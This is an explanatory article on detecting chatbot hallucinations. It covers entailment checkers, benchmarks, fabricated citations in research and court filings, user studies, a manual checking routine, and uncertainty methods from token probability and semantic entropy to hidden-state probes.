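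An entailment model takes a document and a claim and estimates the probability that the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained a small one, with 770 million parameters, on artificial examples, many of which required combining facts from several sentences. Its balanced accuracy was about 75%, roughly equal to GPT-4's, at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of supported claims the model accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The low cost makes it practical to check every answer before a user sees it, but at 75% the check will miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

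Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, a collection of almost 18,000 chatbot answers in which people marked the unsupported words, to train and compare these detectors. The answers were summaries, responses to questions about retrieved passages, and descriptions of structured business data. Researchers usually report results on it as F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as F1@K. GPT-4 Turbo, given only instructions, reached an F1 of 63% at identifying answers with at least one unsupported passage. A Llama model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the collection, reached 79%. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) matched that with a far smaller model that can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. Training on marked examples mattered more here than model size, though the GPT-4 Turbo result is old and a current model would probably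 do better.

Other tests rank the chatbots instead of the detectors. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) consists of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three language models from different developers first check whether a reply properly addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in it. The first check stops a chatbot from scoring well by copying one safe sentence. Using three models reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own style. The best score at launch was 83.6%.

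Since 2023, the software company Vectara has ranked chatbots on how faithfully they summarize text. In an early test, its researchers gave chatbots 10 to 20 facts to summarize, and the chatbots still added errors, according to The New York Times' *Chatbots may ‘hallucinate’ more often than many realise*. As models improved, short articles no longer distinguished between them. In November 2025, Vectara switched to about 7,700 longer and more varied articles, and several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced unfaithful summaries more than 10% of the time. Vectara measures these rates with its own classifier, so they also reflect the classifier's mistakes.

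Summaries can also be unfaithful in ways that are hard to see. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analyzed almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers and abstracts written by ten models. Up to 73% of the summaries contained inaccurate conclusions. An exaggeration may change only a few words. If a paper reports that a drug helped the patients in one trial, and the summary says that the drug helps patients, every name and number can still match. A checker that looks for overlapping words will pass the sentence, and an entailment model has to detect that the summary no longer limits the finding to that trial. The 73% is much higher than Vectara's rates, mainly because the two teams looked for different faults in different texts.

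Professional tools that retrieve documents have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Where automatic checking goes wrong

Splitting can create errors or hide them. If a program doesn't connect "three years later" with the opening of the bridge, it may date the move to Hamburg three years after Voss's graduation and then mark a true statement as false. Splitting can also hide a false link between two facts. Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge closed because its designer had used cheap steel. "The bridge closed" and "the designer used cheap steel" may both be true even though the bridge closed for lack of traffic, so the program needs to keep the cause as a separate claim.

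The number of claims also depends on the splitter. A splitter that treats "won a national medal in 1921" as one claim would find 19 claims in the biography, 11 of them supported, which would lower the score from 60% to 58%. Scores from different splitters are therefore not strictly comparable.

A weak search can make true claims look unsupported by missing the pages that support them. It can also return pages about the wrong person. If two engineers are named Clara Voss, a biography that mixes their lives may pass every check, because each claim matches a page about one of them.

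The source may itself be false. In June 2026, Techdirt's *hallucinations* page carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. A checker that searched for one of these names would find what looks like a news article supporting it. Several such pages may look like independent confirmation when they have all copied one invention. A checker should therefore prefer the original source, in this case the EFF's own staff list, to a count of matching pages.

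Recent events cause a different problem, because there may be no reliable account of them yet. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its articles on the claims. A search before publication might have found little except the rumor, but the later errors must have come from failing to find or use the published correction.

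Another test the same week had a better result. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, and state propaganda that fact-checkers have followed for months is probably easier to debunk than a new fake image. Neither test supports a general conclusion about whether chatbots with web access are safe for news.

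Finally, the judge is usually a language model and can misjudge the evidence it is given. It may accept a passage as support because the topic matches, overlook a "not", or rely on what it learned in training when the passage says something else. If the judge and the chatbot learned the same misconception, the judge may approve the false claim. A second judge from another developer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

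### Checking citations

A citation appears to save the checker from having to find the evidence, but the checker still has to confirm that the cited work exists, that details such as the author, date and page are right, and that the work says what the chatbot attributes to it. A real work can be cited with the correct details and still not support the claim.

Researchers at Deakin University in Australia measured the first two. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions and then checked all 176 citations. Mallett (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, gives the results:

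| Result | Citations | Share of all 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Work does not exist | 35 | 19.9% |
| Work exists, but details are wrong | 64 | 36.4% |
| Work exists and details are right | 77 | 43.8% |

ChatGPT fabricated a fifth of the references, so the headline of that report is wrong to put the figure at more than half. The larger figure includes real papers cited with errors, such as a wrong year or page number. A reader can usually still find those papers.

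The share of invented works was 6% for major depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the idea that a model invents titles where it recognizes a field but has learned few of its papers. The study covered one older model and three conditions, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots.

It found that more than 94% of the invented citations came with a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a paper online. Of these DOIs, 64% led to a real paper on an unrelated topic, and the rest led nowhere. A working link is therefore no evidence that a reference is genuine, and the reader has to open it and compare the paper's title with the one cited.

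The best-known examples come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that when the other side and the court objected, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. This second mistake is more instructive than the first because the lawyers used ChatGPT to verify its own citations. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

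The database of hallucinations in legal filings maintained by researcher Damien Charlotin contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin includes a case only if a court addressed the matter, and usually only if it found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total therefore excludes fake citations that nobody noticed, and it does not measure how many AI-assisted filings were sound.

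The number of recorded cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though more cases from that period may still come to light. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and considers the number of cases small overall. But the fall could also mean that invented court decisions, which a judge can catch with a quick search, are being replaced by errors that are harder to detect.

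Hicks lists several of these, including real decisions that don't support the point for which a brief cites them and decisions that a later court has overturned. CourtListener, a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project, can show whether a cited case exists by matching the citation against more than 18 million others. To learn whether a decision is still valid, a lawyer needs a citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated it. Only a careful reading can show whether the decision supports the argument.

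*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a January 2026 Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new brief no longer had the quotation marks, but it still described the cases inaccurately, so software that searched only for false quotations would not have flagged it.

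Chatbots also attribute false findings to real scientific papers. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had written with a colleague about poetry workshops and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper did not study memory and contains no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because the work was his own.

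### How well people notice errors unaided

Most readers don't have that advantage, and they tend to judge an answer by how it sounds. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study in which the university's communication scientists compared a fluent chatbot with a curt one. Users rated the fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers. The study measured how credible people found each chatbot, so it doesn't show what share of false claims a reader would catch.

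The consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) warns that research often fails to distinguish between distrusting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Someone may doubt a chatbot and still follow its advice because checking takes too long.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment on the first two. In it, 477 people each asked a supposed health assistant one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers also gave some participants a small warning icon, some a verification button that they had to press, and some a button that they could ignore. Nearly half of those with the optional button pressed it. The icon alone did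 not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. With the optional button, part of the difference may be because the people who chose to check were already more skeptical.

Warnings worked better in an earlier experiment. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine and hallucinated texts. A warning about hallucinations lowered the ratings of the hallucinated texts without significantly changing those of the genuine ones. The results may differ because that warning explained a danger, whereas the Penn State icon only marked an answer as possibly incorrect. Participants who expect to rate accuracy probably also read more critically than people who want a quick answer.

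Access to a chatbot can make people worse at recognizing what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those who had the advice almost stopped doing so. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments show how people respond to a hallucination, not whether chatbots make people less accurate overall.

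### A manual check

A reader who can't rely on noticing errors needs a fixed routine. Illingworth's routine is to ask for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes. Checking all 20 claims about Clara Voss would take about 40 minutes at that rate, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most harm if wrong.

1. Mark the names, numbers, dates, quotations and citations that matter to the decision at hand.
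2. Rewrite each as a full sentence that makes sense without the rest of the answer.
3. Search outside the conversation with a neutral question. "When did the Lindholm Bridge open?" is better than "Lindholm Bridge opened 1903", which favors pages that repeat the claim.
4. Open the source and find the passage. A search summary or a second chatbot's description of the source is not a substitute.
5. Compare the details, including limits such as "in mice", "in one trial" or "may".
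6. If several pages agree, look for the one that the others copied, and judge that one.
7. Record the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

A claim that the reader cannot find in any source may still be true, especially if it concerns a little-known person or a very recent event. But the chatbot's confidence is not evidence for it, so the reader should either leave it out or say that it is unconfirmed. Citations can be held to a stricter standard, because a published paper or court decision normally leaves a record in a library catalog, a journal's website or a legal database. If a thorough search of the right ones finds nothing, the work probably does not exist.

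## Detecting false claims by asking the model several times

When no source covers a claim, or checking every claim would take too long, a detector can look for warning signs in the model's own output. Some methods need only one answer and use the probability the model gave to its words or the confidence it states when asked. Others ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree.

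### Token probability

Token probabilities require no extra computation if the developer makes them available. Multiplying them would give long answers lower scores, so detectors usually average them. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.74. A low average suggests that the answer was a guess.

The probability a model assigns to a response depends on the wording as well as the fact. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer, but its probability is divided among them, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's certainty about the answer.

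Post-training causes a more serious problem, because it makes models give many more wrong answers with high probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the base and chat versions of five models on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave 38 to 104 of these each, while the chat versions gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many as their base models.

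Part of this increase occurs because the chat versions gave high probabilities to more answers, including right ones. But the published counts show that a larger share of their answers above 0.95 was also wrong, at 11–26% compared with 3–4% for the base models. The chat format accounts for only some of the difference. When the researchers removed it in three models, the chat versions still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base versions.

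Reasoning can even reverse the relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. Answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. A cut-off chosen for one mode may therefore perform worse than chance in the other.

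### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

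(p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 before averaging, and one at 25% adds only 0.06. Picking one of four options at random and honestly stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Lower scores are better.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A model's Brier score also improves when it gets more answers right, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

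Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked newer models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 averaged 94.5, and 95% were right. An audit found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be less overconfident than these figures suggest. But its stated confidence would still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it hardly varied.

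Small chat models are even more overconfident. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) partly explains this. The model's hidden state contains a fairly accurate signal of whether the answer is right, but the signal behind its stated confidence points in an almost unrelated direction.

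### SelfCheckGPT

Repeating a question tests the model's confidence without relying on its own estimate. If the model has learned a fact, separate answers should agree. If it is guessing, they should differ, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a detector that needs neither token probabilities nor an outside source. Its most accurate version has four steps:

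1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0.
2. Generate 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the main answer, ask a language model whether each of the 20 other answers supports it.
4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and take the average.

If 14 of the 20 answers support the sentence "She was born in Aarhus" and 6 do not, the sentence scores 0.3. A higher score means the sentence is more suspect.

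The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly false. Each method was scored by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. SelfCheckGPT scored 93% at detecting false sentences, compared with 83–88% for GPT-3's own token probabilities and the 73% expected from random flagging. These scores are high partly because most of the sentences were false. SelfCheckGPT scored 67% at picking out the true sentences, while token probabilities scored 50–54% and random choice would score 27%.

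Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which raised the correlation between the passage scores and human ratings from 0.78 to 0.86. A good source worked better than repeated sampling even in the study that introduced the method, but sampling has the advantage of also working when no such article exists.

### Semantic entropy

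SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one answer. Semantic entropy instead measures how far the answers to a question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each entails the other, put them in the same group, and if no group fits, start a new one.
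3. Divide the number of answers in each group by ten to get its share, p.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up the terms for all the groups.

Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other when read as a reply to the question. The word "Paris" on its own is not a claim about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

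The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A version that simply counts answers performed about as well, and it works with chatbots that don't provide those probabilities.

Suppose someone asks when the Lindholm Bridge, from the invented biography of Clara Voss, opened. The right answer is 1903. The table gives the entropy, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), of three possible sets of ten answers.

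| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 five times, 1905 three times, 1899 twice | 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 | 1.03 |
| 1903 nine times, 1905 once | 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 1905 ten times | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, 2.30. A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the question when the answers split five, three and two. It would pass ten identical wrong answers, because their entropy is 0. This is the method's main weakness, since entropy measures only how much the answers disagree.

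The score also applies to the question as a whole rather than to any one answer. If a user received the single "1905" from the second row, the entropy would be only 0.33. SelfCheckGPT would give that answer a score close to 1, because the other nine contradict it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models, all now old, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning and 0.70 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true.

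Newer tests have given weaker results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent Llama and Qwen models with five extra answers per question. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66. The average token probability of a single answer did better with every model, at 0.67 to 0.76. Using five answers instead of ten, and including multiple-choice questions, may explain part of the drop.

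Token probability can work well here even though Huang and colleagues found it badly calibrated, because an overconfident model may still assign slightly higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues report a larger drop in the AUROC of semantic entropy, from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on chat versions. Post-training does not always weaken the method this much, since the models in the 2024 study had also been post-trained. But it can make a model give the same wrong answer almost every time. For 68.4% of the near-certain errors in the chat versions, all ten repeated answers were identical.

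### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Using four models and two sets of questions, they tested how well detectors could tell self-consistent errors from right answers, and did the same for other errors.

| Detector | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
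|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected them for their lack of variation. Correct answers sometimes varied a little, so the detector could rank them as more suspect than the errors. The other two methods don't depend on variation in the same way, but they also did worse on these errors.

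Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be the ones that repeated sampling is least able to catch.

Reasoning similarly makes a model's repeated answers more likely to agree when they are wrong. Althoubi gave 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems to two Qwen3 models, eight times each, with reasoning on and off. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the chance that two of them matched. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. With the smaller model, for example, it rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often.

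Models also make consistent errors when they have learned common misconceptions in training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average entropy was 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, so repeated answers to a question were usually close to unanimous, whether right or wrong.

In a multiple-choice test, agreement may also come from the model's preference for a certain letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of graduate-level science questions for every person who ran the test, even with different prompts. Some of this agreement depended on the order of the options. Althoubi cites a test in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Anyone sampling answers to a multiple-choice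 question should therefore shuffle the options each time.

Asking again rarely corrects a repeated error. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered wrongly twice. Asking again in the same chat corrected one answer by the third turn and three by the tenth, while asking in a new chat corrected none. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice.

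### Choosing how to sample

Extra answers help most when the first few might miss an alternative. If the model gives a different answer 10% of the time, five samples have a 41% chance of including it, ten have a 65% chance and twenty have an 88% chance. The gain soon becomes small compared with the added computation. In the SelfCheckGPT study, reducing the extra answers from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiment takes even less computation but misses more.

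Changing the temperature changes the score. In the earlier example with three possible birth months, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, although the model has not learned anything. A cut-off chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another. At temperature 0 the answers should normally be identical, so the test provides no information.

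*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model whose token probabilities showed almost complete certainty in the answer "D", but which answered D, A, B, D and C when asked five times. A token with a probability above 99.9% would hardly ever change under the same settings, so the two measurements probably used different settings, which makes the example easy to misread.

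Rewording the question can reveal recoverable errors that repetition misses. Kim and colleagues take a right answer to a new wording as evidence that the model can access the fact without new information or changes to its parameters. Rewording still misses persistent errors, and someone has to check that each new wording asks for the same thing.

A second model can catch some persistent errors, because two models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, where other models seldom shared the errors that one model made repeatedly. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but all left out the final element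 of a count.

Models from different companies are not fully independent. In Sánchez's test, six leading models answered questions whose evidence was buried among irrelevant documents. Of the questions that at least one model missed, four or more models missed 47%, although a provisional regrading reduced the figure to 14%. Comparing two models' answers still reveals a problem when both are wrong in different ways, and fails only when they give the same false answer.

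A second model used to check the first should answer the question itself. Manakul and colleagues tried using a LLaMA model's average token probabilities to judge text that GPT-3 had written. The method scored 75% at finding false sentences, barely above the 73% expected from random flagging.

Long answers have to be split into claims before they can be compared. If a chatbot writes a biography twice, one version may describe the person's family and the other their career, so the texts will differ even if every fact is right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split each biography into claims. For each claim, the model also wrote six questions that the claim could answer. The researchers asked GPT-4 each question three times, included the original claim when grouping the replies, and averaged the entropy over the six questions. If more than half of the replies to a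 question said the answer was unknown or unavailable, they gave that question the maximum entropy.

The researchers tested this method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, about 21 little-known people. It found the false claims more reliably than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its errors came mainly from its questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

The table compares the extra work that each choice requires.

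| Choice | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Token probability | None, if the developer provides it |
| Stated confidence | One number, in the same reply or a second one |
| SelfCheckGPT on an eight-sentence answer | 20 answers and 160 checks by a language model |
| Semantic entropy on a short answer | 10 answers and between 18 and 90 entailment checks |
| Semantic entropy with three wordings | 30 answers, more entailment checks, and two rewordings to write and check |
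| Semantic entropy with a second model | 20 answers, half of them from the second model, and more entailment checks |
| Semantic entropy on a biography with 20 claims | 120 questions and 360 short answers, plus entailment checks |

The number of entailment checks for a short answer depends on how many groups the answers form. If all ten answers agree, nine comparisons in two directions are enough, but if they all differ, it takes 45.

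A smaller checking model can reduce the computation needed. SelfCheckGPT scored 92.5% with a small entailment model and 93.4% with a large language model. The next section describes classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a single answer.

### Grouping mistakes and questions with several right answers

The entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged the question.

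For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, grouping two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would put the year and the full date in one group. But a rule that is too loose can hide real disagreement. For example, the right and wrong names for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib differ by only one letter. If the entailment model missed that difference, both names would go in one group and the measured uncertainty would be zero.

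Even with perfect grouping, entropy can be high when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose a user asks for a river in Germany and gets the Rhine four times, the Elbe three times, the Danube twice and the Weser once. The entropy is 1.28, higher than in the first row of the bridge example, yet every answer is true. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that having several valid answers raised the scores of every uncertainty method it tested. Token probability is also affected, because the total probability is divided among the right answers.

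*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that on sets of ambiguous questions, the probability of a single answer often predicted errors better than semantic entropy, a more complicated method. A user can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking about one claim at a time. For example, "Does the Weser flow through Germany?" has only one right answer, so disagreement among the model's answers is a much better sign of an error.

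Asking a vague question several times can fail to reveal a wrong answer. If someone asks when "the bridge" opened without saying which one, the model may choose the same bridge every time and give its date consistently. That date may be correct for that bridge but wrong for the one the user meant. *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty scores were lower for vague questions than for wrong answers.

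## Detecting false claims from the model's internal activity

A probe reads the numbers in the model's hidden state, so it needs only one answer, whereas repeated sampling needs several extra answers and misses errors that come out the same every time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give a reason to expect the hidden state to contain information about truth. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. To predict both continuations well, the model needs some internal trace of whether the sentence was true. Despite the title, the study tested for falsehood, not for an intention to deceive.

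### How to build a probe

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect statements or answers, some true and some false.
2. Check each one against a source and label it.
3. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the recorded numbers. The model itself does not change.
5. Test the classifier on subjects that were not in the training data.

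Layers near the input mostly process wording, and the last layers mostly prepare the next token, so researchers usually try several layers. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, uses the layer with the highest AUROC on examples held back from training. The final test needs different examples, because the best of many layers will score well on the set used to choose it.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

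p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. The function σ turns the total, including b, into a score between 0 and 1. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose h contained only 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and b was −0.2. The total would be 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the score would be 0.75.

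If the probe learned to predict falsehood, a score of 0.75 should mean that three out of four such statements are false, but only when the mix of true and false statements is like that in the training data. If half of the training statements were false, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a statement is false. If only a tenth of a chatbot's real statements are false, those odds are nine times lower, at 1 to 3, so the same score means a 25% chance of falsehood. It is therefore safer to use the score to rank statements, or to choose a cut-off using realistic examples, than to read it as a probability.

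### From SAPLMA to semantic entropy probes

Azaria and Mitchell called their detector SAPLMA, short for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". Its classifier is not a linear probe but a small neural network with three hidden layers. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false sentences by taking a value from another row of a table, so hydrogen appears both with its real atomic number, 1, and with 34. They trained the classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth.

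With the best layer of OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, accuracy averaged 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With Llama 2 7B, it averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Guessing would give 50%, and prompting OPT with a few labeled examples gave only 54%.

SAPLMA did less well on 245 sentences generated by OPT. Its accuracy was at most 64% and its AUROC at most 0.76. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although human checkers found that only 49% were. Raising the cut-off for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 improved the best layer's accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, which judged the sentences from their text alone, was right 84% of the time. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th, so a layer chosen on artificial sentences may be a poor choice for a chatbot's own output.

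SAPLMA needs someone to label the training sentences. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training a linear probe to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state for one answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained the probe to tell the groups apart from the hidden states, so the trained probe doesn't need extra answers.

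The researchers used four sets of questions and five models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. For short answers, the AUROC for separating high from low entropy ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. A version that read only the end of the question, before the model began to answer, did almost as well. A chatbot could use such a score to decide, before it starts to write, whether to search the web.

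On question sets like those in training, semantic entropy probes were about as good at finding false answers as probes trained on correctness labels. On new question sets, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than sampling ten answers and calculating the entropy directly. Because they predict disagreement between answers, they should also miss errors that the model repeats every time, as sampling does.

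### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes give one score to a whole sentence or answer, but a long answer can mix real names with invented ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, therefore score every token as the model generates it. They look for invented entities, such as people, dates, places and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

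To get labels, the researchers had models write long answers to thousands of questions about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, not supported or having too little information to judge. The last two labels counted as hallucinations. The full training set had about 25,000 answers.

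Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the most suspicious token in each entity. If the entity is false, at least one of its tokens should get a high score, and if it is true, all of them should get low scores.

The researchers tested a plain linear probe and one with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers before the probe. The table shows AUROC and recall for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall measured at the cut-off where 10% of correct items are wrongly flagged.

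| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Recall with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy is largest for long answers. For short trivia answers, a simpler method can be enough. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92.

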